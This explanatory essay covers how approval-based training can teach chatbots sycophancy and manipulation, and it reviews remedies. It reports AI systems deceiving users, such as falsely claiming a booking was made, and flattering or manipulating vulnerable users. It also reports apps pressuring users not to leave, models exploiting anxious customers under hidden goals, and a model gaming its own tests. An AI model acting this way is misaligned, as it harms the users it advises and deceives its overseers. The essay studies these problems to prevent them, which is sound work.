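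A sceptic could object that simulated conversations can't show how advice changes values, because a simulated user has no values to shift and doesn't live with the consequences of its decisions. If a model playing a widower filled in a values questionnaire before and after the chat, a change in its answers would only show the model's prediction of how such a character would respond. The model may also give in more readily than a real person, or carry on politely when a real person would close the app.

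Tests with simulated users can't measure whether a chatbot changes people's values, but they can show that it repeats a one-sided list of complaints or invents a deadline. Both are faults whether or not anyone is swayed. Crash-test dummies can't be injured either, but engineers learn from them because other research has linked the forces on a dummy to injuries in people. Simulated conversations still lack such a link. Researchers could build it by using the same rules to score conversations from a randomised trial with real people, then checking whether the chatbots with worse scores shifted participants' values further.

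## How training on user approval rewards influence

A chatbot can flatter Dana or set her against Chris even if nobody designed it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that rewarding a chatbot for users' approval can by itself produce such behaviour.

Preference models and thumbs-up ratings reward what people like at the time, not how the advice turns out. The argument that this rewards influence also assumes that a reply can change what its reader wants or approves of. The experiments on moral judgments and value priorities support that assumption, at least for short periods. If some replies score higher because they change the reader, training will make them more common, just as it makes polite replies more common. This requires no intention, because the training program only compares scores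 and adjusts the model's parameters.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics for one kind of reply, agreement with a user's false belief. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on a preference model's scores.) In an idealised version of this training, each reply's probability changes as follows, after which the program rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

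new probability = old probability × e^(β × r)

Here r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose half of the chatbot's possible replies to Dana agree that Chris is selfish. Those replies score 1 and the rest score 0. Training raises the share that agrees from 50% to 73% with β = 1, and to 88% with β = 2. If only 1% had agreed at the start, β = 1 would raise the share to just under 3%. This kind of training mostly amplifies what a model already does fairly often.

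Training can make agreement more common even if agreeing replies score worse on average. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies score −0.5 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Their average is −0.15, while disagreeing replies score 0. Training that only weakly favors high scores (β = 0.1) makes agreement very slightly rarer, but stronger training (β = 1) raises it from 50% to 72% because the charming replies become much more common. A company that checked only average scores would miss this increase.

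In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, agreement often earned the higher score, and the models' behaviour drifted in every set-up. But their mathematical analysis assumes that people's preferences are fixed, so it explains how training amplifies replies that people already like but leaves open whether training also favours replies that change people.

### Three routes to approval

The simplest way for the chatbot to earn a high score is to please Dana by telling her what she already believes. It doesn't have to change her, though its agreement may leave her surer of herself. This works even if a paid rater does the scoring, provided that raters like agreeable replies.

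Training can also teach a chatbot to pick out susceptible users. A message may reveal that someone is lonely or trusts easily, and the chatbot can learn to answer such people differently. It has little opportunity to learn this from paid raters, since it usually has no information about them. Users' own ratings provide much more opportunity, and companies have good reasons to use those ratings, which are free and show what each user likes.

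The chatbot can also change the user over several turns. Its first reply might make Dana angrier, and an angrier Dana might like its second reply more. Training rewards this only if approval of the later reply also counts in favour of the earlier one.

None of these routes favours a particular value. If Dana writes in anger about her independence, she will probably approve of replies that stress independence. The next morning, feeling guilty, she might prefer replies about loyalty. Training on approval would tend to reinforce whichever priority the situation had brought to mind.

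### Experiments with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested the argument by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. Other models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the ones that got a thumbs-up, then collected new ratings.

In one test, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage them, which is an extreme form of pleasing the user.

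The researchers then made the test more realistic by having only 2% of the users approve of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to that 2% and sensible advice to everyone else. It did so even when the trait that distinguished these users gave no hint that they were gullible.

A hypothetical example shows why such a small group matters. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and 90% of them approve of encouragement but only 10% approve of sensible advice. Among other users, 90% approve of sensible advice. Giving everyone sensible advice earns approval 88.4% of the time. Encouraging only the susceptible users raises this to 90%, a change a company would hardly notice. But approval among susceptible users rises from 10% to 90%, and training responds to those conversations too. Standard tests may also miss the problem. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible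 users scored the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The evidence that chatbots learn to change users over several turns comes from conversations of only two turns. In one test, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. In another test, a tool for booking tickets failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to discourage the trip ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"), since users who no longer wanted a ticket wouldn't complain about not getting one.

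When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't reliably reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it can't show whether the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers had instructed the simulated users to approve of harmful replies. They also acknowledge that their test with undecided users was unrealistic. The experiments show that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit flaws in people's ratings, but not how common such flaws are. When the researchers rewarded approval over up to ten turns, training became unstable and the chatbot did not become noticeably more harmful. It is therefore still a prediction that a companion app could learn to reshape Dana's wishes over months.

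Later simulations showed a similar pattern in other settings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were told to stay truthful. However, these models were addressing audiences rather than advising someone about their own life.

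### Approval from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on real users' approval. Users could mark a reply with a heart, and did so for about one reply in a thousand. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant in the second week.

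The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and added its score to rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to an ordinary version of the assistant or to one of two versions trained partly on hearts. Hearts rose by 9.7% when the new reward had a low weight and by 28% when it had a higher one. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The assistant became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 4% at the low weight and 16% at the higher one.

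A 28% rise means 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. Meta gained those 28 extra hearts by changing the assistant's manner for everyone who used that version.

The assistant also began to say goodbye too often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the assistant said it turn after turn. Users often give a heart as they leave, so farewells predicted hearts, and training produced more farewells. The experiment measured only users' reactions to replies, so it is evidence that training on approval pleases users in unplanned ways, but not that it changes what they want.

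OpenAI had a more public failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that the company described as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The problem was clear by 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions. The next day it began returning users to the earlier version, and it finished about 24 hours later.

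In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward. The company believes that these ratings, together with changes to memory and newer data, weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and has not published a test of each change separately, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

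Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In a trial, a small number of users liked the new version, while some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it followed the users' judgement over the testers'. A company can therefore favour agreeable models when choosing which to release, even if it never trains on users' ratings. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admits that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

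### Training for warmth

Companies also train chatbots directly to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else this training changes. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and asked the models factual and medical questions.

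The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user also expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points. It was 12.1 points when users expressed an emotion and also stated a false belief. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase on any of the four tests.)

The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models mostly did as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the problem. The warm models still refused harmful requests, and most did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company relying on those tests could easily miss the problem.

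The researchers suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, and that models learn this link between kindness and softened truth from human writing. If so, a chatbot trained to be gentle might be more likely to agree when Dana, in tears, says that partners who cancel twice usually leave within a year. But the main tests used questions with known answers, and the evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily in personal advice is only early. The researchers also trained the models on examples, not on approval, but the experiment is still relevant because a company that wants users to like its chatbot has an obvious reason to make it warm.

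### Other rewards and users' preferences

Companies train chatbots on more than user approval. OpenAI also rewards replies for being correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written principles. In Meta's experiment, the reward for hearts had a weight of at most 0.3, while helpfulness and safety together had a weight of 1. These other rewards can outweigh approval. Training can also reduce sycophancy, as Anthropic's recent progress in relationship advice shows.

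But these other rewards probably help less with a question like Dana's. A program can't check whether she should leave Chris the way it can check a calculation, so the score has to depend more on how good the advice looks to a rater or another model. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested, for instance, did little to discourage replies that took over the user's judgment.

Users may also not want more sycophancy than they already get. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, one to be strongly sycophantic, and one to put accuracy before agreement. Participants rated the sycophantic versions no higher for respect, satisfaction or trust than the one with no special instructions.

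The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic, though. In a separate test, it agreed with users' stated views on one set of questions 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the accuracy-first version. People rated the accuracy-first version 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than the ordinary one on five-point scales. Ratings like these would discourage a company from making its chatbot less sycophantic, though they would give it no reason to make it more so.

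With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest preference for flattery. The accuracy-first version may also have seemed colder, so people may have disliked its tone rather than its disagreement. Preferences could also differ when people discuss personal problems. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated themselves 13% more likely to return to an agreeable AI after discussing a conflict, but the alternative was an AI that took the other side. Ibrahim and colleagues offered a neutral alternative, and just over half of their participants still chose the sycophantic chatbot.

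### Engagement and subscriptions

A company that sells subscriptions or advertising can also profit when people keep talking, whether or not they enjoy it. This incentive can conflict with seeking users' approval. For example, Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye too soon, while some companion apps try to stop people from leaving.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app, chatting briefly and then saying goodbye. The researchers judged the app's reply to the goodbye manipulative in 59% of cases for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. They found no manipulative replies from Flourish, a wellbeing app.

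They then had 1,161 people chat with a companion app for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The app answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the ones they had found. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read similar exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
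|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |

The paper's headline claim is that manipulative farewells increase engagement by up to 14 times, measured by the number of messages people sent. Time spent increased less, with the most effective reply keeping people for 98 seconds instead of 16. Curiosity and anger explained the additional messages better than enjoyment did, and in a sample of people who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

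Users may complain or cancel when a companion is needy or threatening, which gives companies some reason to avoid those replies. The hint about one more thing worked best and caused no detectable backlash, so complaints and cancellations are unlikely to make companies drop it. An app that keeps Dana talking about Chris after she meant to stop has more chances to repeat its advice, though one extra minute won't change her values.

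The study doesn't show that training for engagement produced these replies. They could also come from instructions written for a particular character, or from fiction in the training text. Flourish sold no paid extras, which fits the idea that financial incentives matter, but it is only one app. Chai earned money from both advertising and paid extras, and in 2023 its researchers described selecting replies likely to keep users chatting. Yet it had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, so a financial incentive alone poorly predicts how manipulative an app will be.

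A company can also introduce a commercial goal after training, through hidden instructions. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on everyday choices, such as between a $150 travel voucher and a $420 refund. The researchers first recorded which option each model recommended, then instructed it, without the customer's knowledge, to get the customer to take the other one. Among the nine open models, the share of replies pushing the other option rose from 14% to 54%.

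Some customers said they were too anxious to think straight, while otherwise identical customers said they were calm. The instruction increased how often replies used the customer's situation as leverage, by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. The difference was 10.4 points for customers short of money, but there was none for customers with nobody to talk to. Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money worries in this way. GPT-6.1 Sol was the only model that largely ignored the hidden goal, pushing it in at most 2.1% of replies, so a model doesn't have to act on every incentive a company gives it.

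## Training objectives that limit undue influence

A company that wants to stop rewarding undue influence needs a different training objective, but choosing one is difficult because advice can change the values a person uses to judge it. Suppose Dana puts loyalty first on Monday and independence first by Friday, partly because of the chatbot. The company could train on Dana's Monday judgment of the advice, the Friday judgment, or some combination of the two.

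### Whose judgment counts

Training methods usually assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores every reply. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) present a mathematical model in which the scores depend on the person's state of mind, and the AI's replies can change that state. A training objective then has to specify which state of mind determines each reply's score.

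Their main example is about Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, but the same numbers can be applied to Dana. Suppose she talks to a companion app on three evenings, and each evening the app can either give a balanced reply or urge her to put herself first. At the start, Dana would rate a balanced reply 10 and urging −100. The day after an evening of urging, she would rate urging 100 and a balanced reply −100. A balanced reply would then restore her original ratings.

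| Whose judgment counts | Balanced reply all three evenings | Urging all three evenings | What the objective selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana as she was at the start | 30 | −300 | Balanced |
| Dana as she is each evening | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Urging |
| Dana as she is at the end | 30 | 300 | Urging |
| Both Danas, neither of whom may lose out compared with balanced replies | 30 and −300 | −300 and 300 | Balanced |

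Mixing the two replies never does better. Counting Dana's opinion each evening favours changing her, because two very happy evenings outweigh one bad one. Using her final opinion favours changing her even more. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on people's comparisons partly resembles this, since people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Their approval may then be a result of the influence, as with reflective endorsement.

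Serving the earlier Dana avoids that problem but can trap people in harmful preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking, and then keeps encouraging them. Ruth, whose husband is violent, would be in the same position if a chatbot learned that she wanted to try harder to be a good wife. Asking her again every month might not help, because the chatbot's encouragement could have strengthened that wish.

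Serving a person's earlier preferences also doesn't guarantee that the AI will leave the person unchanged. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however much he came to hate it.

The objective in the last row permits influence only if no version of the person would consider it worse than no influence. In three of the paper's five examples, an AI that follows this objective does nothing. That is reassuring in Bob's case, but Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired, scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is up and moving, she wants the nudges. Many people who would object to what happened to Bob would be happy with what happened to Diana, even though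 the two cases are mathematically identical.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including one that uses the opinions a person would have formed without the AI. Each either allowed bad influence in some cases or ruled out too much good influence. A company therefore has to make a moral judgment about which changes to people's values are acceptable, though it can still reduce the training reward for clearly bad ones.

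### Penalising changes in preferences

One way to limit undue influence is to penalize a system for changing people's preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this on software that chooses which posts or videos people see. They trained a model on users' past choices to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They also estimated how preferences would develop if people saw a random selection, as a stand-in for having no recommender.

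The new recommender then earned points in three ways, with equal weight:

score = value to the user now + value by their starting preferences + value by their "natural" preferences

If a recommender shifts a user's taste from cooking videos to angry political ones, the political videos score well on the first term but badly on the other two.

In simulations, the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. But the value of the recommendations rose from −0.08 to 6.21 when judged by users' starting preferences, and from −1.09 to 4.57 when judged by their natural preferences. These results assume the researchers know exactly how users' preferences change. The penalty worked almost as well when they used the predictive model for training instead. However, the model estimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, so a company relying on such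 a model could badly underestimate the harm its current system does.

For a chatbot, the equivalent might be:

score = approval − λ × predicted shift in values

Suppose a one-sided reply to Dana would earn 2 points of approval and shift her personal-focus score by 0.4, while a balanced reply would earn 1.5 and shift it by 0.1. With λ = 3, the balanced reply scores higher, 1.2 to 0.8. But the same penalty would discourage the chatbot from giving Ruth the help she most needs. If telling her that the violence is not her fault would earn 1.5 points and shift her values by 0.6, that reply would score −0.3, lower than a bland remark that earns 0.5 and changes nothing.

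Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method also penalises harmless changes. A developer could exempt some kinds of change, such as a user coming to believe that they deserve to be safe, but would then be deciding which values are good for people.

There are practical obstacles too. The experiments on chatbots and values measured average shifts after whole conversations, which is too coarse for scoring individual replies. It is also unclear what Dana's "natural" preferences would be without the chatbot. She might have phoned her sister, who can't stand Chris, or gone to sleep.

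### Taking away the benefit of influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes giving the AI no credit for what it gains by changing people. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. Its examples include a person's political beliefs, and Dana's feelings about Chris would also fit the definition.

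In their simplest test, a simulated agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point for taking the long path and 10 for the short one, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the researchers calculate the agent's reward as if the person were still there, whatever the agent does, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path.

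The same idea could apply to a chatbot that can make Dana angrier before advising her. Suppose an inflammatory first reply scores 1 and a neutral one scores 1.5. For the next reply, an angry Dana would give "leave him" 3 points, while a calm Dana would give it 1 and "talk in the morning" 2. Ordinary training over both turns favours making her angry and then telling her to leave, which scores 4, over staying neutral and then suggesting she talk in the morning, which scores 3.5. If the company instead scores the second reply as the calm Dana would have scored it, the first strategy's total falls to 2 and training favours the calmer conversation.

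The company would have to estimate what the calm Dana would have said, because it can observe her after only one of the two first replies. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone generally can't reveal these effects over several steps. A simulation can, but its results depend on its assumptions about people. The company would also have to decide which parts of Dana's mind are delicate. This is awkward when the reward is her approval, because if her feelings, beliefs and values are all off limits, there may be little left for her approval to depend on.

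A system can still influence users even if its training doesn't reward it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Their method slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but couldn't stop it because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences a little. Rahman and colleagues' experiment with chatbots given neutral instructions suggests that real people may respond similarly.

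The method also gives no credit for good influence. If the chatbot helped Dana calm down, and she could then think more clearly about the next reply, the chatbot would get no extra credit for having calmed her.

### Limiting optimisation across turns

A simpler way to discourage long manipulative strategies is to stop rewarding a reply for what happens several turns later. In the three-evening example, urging Dana to put herself first earns the app 110 fewer points on the first evening (−100 instead of 10) and 90 more on each later evening, so it raises the total only when all three evenings are counted. Training that counts only one evening at a time would not teach the app to start urging her.

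The danger is that short-sighted training favours replies that are too short-sighted to help. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by adding an overseer's opinion of how useful each step will be later:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer has to judge the step without seeing what it led to. The AI can still learn to ask Dana an uncomfortable question that will help her next week, as long as the overseer can see why it would help. But it has no incentive to learn a strategy that works for reasons the overseer doesn't understand.

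Researchers at Google DeepMind tested MONA on three artificial tasks, none of which involved giving advice to a person. In one, a model had to write tests for a computer program and then write the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that almost any program would pass. It received a lower measured reward with MONA but wrote better programs. In another task, a model making loan decisions could secretly pass on an applicant's nationality. In the third, an agent in a small grid world could block a camera.

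Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot solve sycophancy that occurs within a single reply, such as flattery. They don't recommend the method for today's systems because it could also prevent an AI from learning good strategies that people haven't thought of. The overseer is another weak point, since a model can still gain the overseer's approval by making its advice sound wiser than it is.

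Short horizons can even encourage bad influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks now but erodes trust later. A system that optimizes only one step ahead ignores that loss, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. Flattery may work the same way if a user enjoys it tonight but resents it in a month. Shortening the horizon is therefore a sensible precaution against a companion app that slowly changes its users, but a poor one against an app that flatters them.

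### Rewarding hindsight

If people's immediate opinions of advice are unreliable, a company could simulate the advice's consequences before having it rated, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) do in *RLHS*. After a conversation, a language model plays a user who makes a decision, and the simulation then reveals how the decision turned out. An evaluator, here also a language model, then rates the advice. Waiting to ask real users would be slower, and would mean letting people live with bad advice in order to learn from it.

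Researchers trained small models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot knew the features of three products and the customer didn't. Under ordinary training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while customers' actual results got worse. One model told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when none did, while the model trained on ratings given in hindsight told the truth.

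Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two kinds of chatbot.

| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning how the choice turned out (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returning the product | 64% | 23% |

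A company that looked only at immediate satisfaction would have missed the large difference in regret. That difference is the best evidence from real people that changing the training objective can help. But the benefit for sycophancy was small. On a general test where lower scores are better, the hindsight model scored 0.667, the original model 0.685 and the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700.

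Hindsight training works partly because the chatbot's claims can't affect the simulated result. For example, a false promise of 8K resolution doesn't change the screen. This is also why hindsight training is compatible with MONA's rule against using real outcomes. If the real Dana reported back after a year, the chatbot might have changed the standards by which she judges that year. A simulation that doesn't take the conversation as input avoids this problem.

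Simulating what happens if Dana leaves Chris is much harder than establishing whether a screen has 8K resolution, which is a matter of fact. A model asked to imagine Dana's next year would probably produce a typical story from its training text. If those stories usually end with a woman happier on her own, training the chatbot with these simulations would favour telling people to leave. The chatbot would learn from the simulation's mistakes even though, as Liang and colleagues rightly say, it has no incentive to distort the simulation.

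Someone also has to judge how the imagined year turned out. Dana might be content whether she left or stayed, because either choice could change the standards she judges by. Hindsight therefore helps most with factual questions, such as whether a plan is affordable, and much less with the choice between loyalty and independence.

### Training against sycophancy

Companies can also train directly against sycophancy. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google fine-tuned models on simple artificial examples in which a user's stated opinion was unrelated to whether a claim was true. The models then repeated users' opinions less often. This works because the trainers know the right answer, which they rarely do when a user describes a quarrel.

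Developers could test a chatbot's relationship advice by telling it the same story from each partner's side. A chatbot that tells Dana that Chris is selfish, and tells Chris that Dana is demanding, is probably agreeing with whoever is typing. A training reward could penalise such pairs of answers without anyone having to know who was right, but a chatbot with a consistent bias, such as always blaming the man, would avoid the penalty.

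The most relevant published result is Claude Opus 4.7's improvement on relationship advice. Its new training conversations may only partly explain the improvement, and we can't infer from it whether users made better decisions.

Williams and colleagues found that chatbots trained on user feedback learned to manipulate users. They tried to prevent this by mixing in ordinary safety training and by having another model filter out bad replies. Both methods helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation that the filter missed. This is a reason to keep testing a model with new methods after training, because it may have learned to manipulate in ways that one judge doesn't detect.

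Overdoing this training would produce a chatbot that disagrees by reflex. With someone like Ruth, arguing the husband's side could be dangerous. Rewarding disagreement would be as crude as rewarding agreement. Training should instead reward support that fits the evidence, which in personal advice is mostly whatever the user chose to mention.

### Rewarding clarity and long-term wellbeing

A reward could instead favour replies that help people work out what they care about. For example, a grader might check whether a reply to Dana stays neutral about her options, as some counsellors aim to, and leaves the decision to her.

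Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, include something like this in a broader proposal. They want AI companies to offer at least one mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term wellbeing, which people could choose to turn on. They suggest three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Graders could score single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to see another perspective, or comforting someone without endorsing their interpretation.
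- A model could learn to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out for the user.
- People could compare whole conversations after weeks or months, preferring those that led to less regret or greater clarity.

Predictions could provide feedback on each reply during the conversation. If the predicted outcome goes from 5 to 6 after one reply and then to 4 after the next, the replies score +1 and −2. The total is −1, which equals the overall change, so the chatbot can't raise its total by making a user worse and then better again. This helps to identify which reply caused the decline, but the predictions can only be as good as the definition of wellbeing they are based on.

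Anderson and colleagues did not train a model, so these training objectives are untested. The signals that are easiest to measure are also the easiest for a chatbot to satisfy without helping anyone. A chatbot could learn to ask "What matters most to you here?" in every conversation, even when someone wants a recommendation and has already answered that question several times. Even sincere questions can shift people's values, so rewarding questions wouldn't make the chatbot neutral.

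A deeper problem with measures of wellbeing is that an AI can raise them by changing how users judge their lives, without improving those lives. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat more healthily. If the company rewards the assistant for her later satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health because that is easier than changing her diet. Alice would then be truly satisfied but no healthier. Similarly, a chatbot could raise Ruth's satisfaction with life by lowering her expectations of marriage. A company that rewards wellbeing would therefore need some measures that don't depend on the user's expectations, such as whether she is safe and still sees her friends.

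Anderson and colleagues would reduce the risk of paternalism by letting users choose among a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them and a "coach" that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain any objection in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it. They also want follow-up questions to be voluntary and to collect as little information as possible, because a company that asks how someone's marriage is going will hold very private information.

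Letting users choose makes the idea much easier to defend, but it may limit how many people benefit, since many of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred a sycophantic chatbot. Dana might sensibly choose the coach on a quiet Sunday, then switch it off on the night of the quarrel. A short delay before it switches off might help, though it would restrict her freedom somewhat.

### The companies' written principles

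Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution generally favours good judgment over strict rules. It uses strict rules in some cases, such as where mistakes would be severe or where the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate Claude. It says Claude should respect people's right to reach their own conclusions and avoid fostering reliance that they would not endorse on reflection. It also says Claude can give emotional support but should care whether the person has other support.

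The constitution allows Claude to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also bars businesses that build products on Claude from having Claude manipulate users against their own interests, for instance by creating false urgency. The companion app's deadline for Dana would clearly break this rule.

OpenAI gives more weight to instructions. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which models follow the company's principles and applicable instructions from developers and users. OpenAI justifies this by citing human autonomy and intellectual freedom. When it introduced an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI said that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. It also let developers and users override most of the guidelines, within limits set by the company. The October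 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) added guidance on supporting people's ties to others and not encouraging emotional reliance on the chatbot.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should serve what people value, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. The company also retired much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, which brings its approach closer to Anthropic's.

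The remaining difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches is largely whether to give more weight to what a user wants now or to what she would want when calmer. Suppose Dana writes at midnight, "Just write the text ending it." Under OpenAI's approach, the chatbot treats her instruction as the clearest sign of what she values, which has a greater risk of helping her do something she will regret in the morning. Under Anthropic's, the chatbot has to imagine what she would endorse on reflection, which has a greater risk of overruling an adult who has made up her mind. A good reply under either approach might be to draft the text and suggest that she send it tomorrow.

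It is harder to tell how much these documents change what models do. Anthropic says the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but admits that Claude may not always follow it. There is earlier evidence that the general method can work. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on an AI's judgments of which replies best followed written principles, and the model became less harmful. But they mainly tested its answers to harmful requests, not its advice about relationships.

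The principles may have contributed to the recent improvements in both companies' test results on personal advice, but the companies changed many other things at the same time, so the cause is unclear. To isolate the effect, a company could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training includes the principles on autonomy, reliance and manipulation, and then compare how they respond in the same personal conversations.

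### Tests with people in distress

None of the experiments described here tested these remedies on distressed people and measured the effects on them. The penalty on preference shifts and the path-specific objectives have been tested only with simulated users or agents, and MONA only on artificial tasks. Hindsight training has been studied with real people, but they were choosing products in an imaginary shop. Nobody has yet trained the wellbeing mode that Anderson and colleagues propose.

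Training against sycophancy and unhealthy reliance has come closest to a real-world test, because Anthropic and OpenAI have released models trained this way to the public, including many people in crisis. But the companies' own tests assess the chatbot's responses and don't measure whether users slept, phoned a friend, or regretted a decision a month later.

A company could find out without withholding help from anyone. Like Meta in its test of hearts, it could randomly assign users to two versions of its chatbot, but with their consent and only after both versions had passed its safety checks. Three months later, it could ask them about their decisions, their relationships and what matters to them. The study would need enough distressed users to analyse separately, since a version that is slightly better for most people could still be worse for distressed users.
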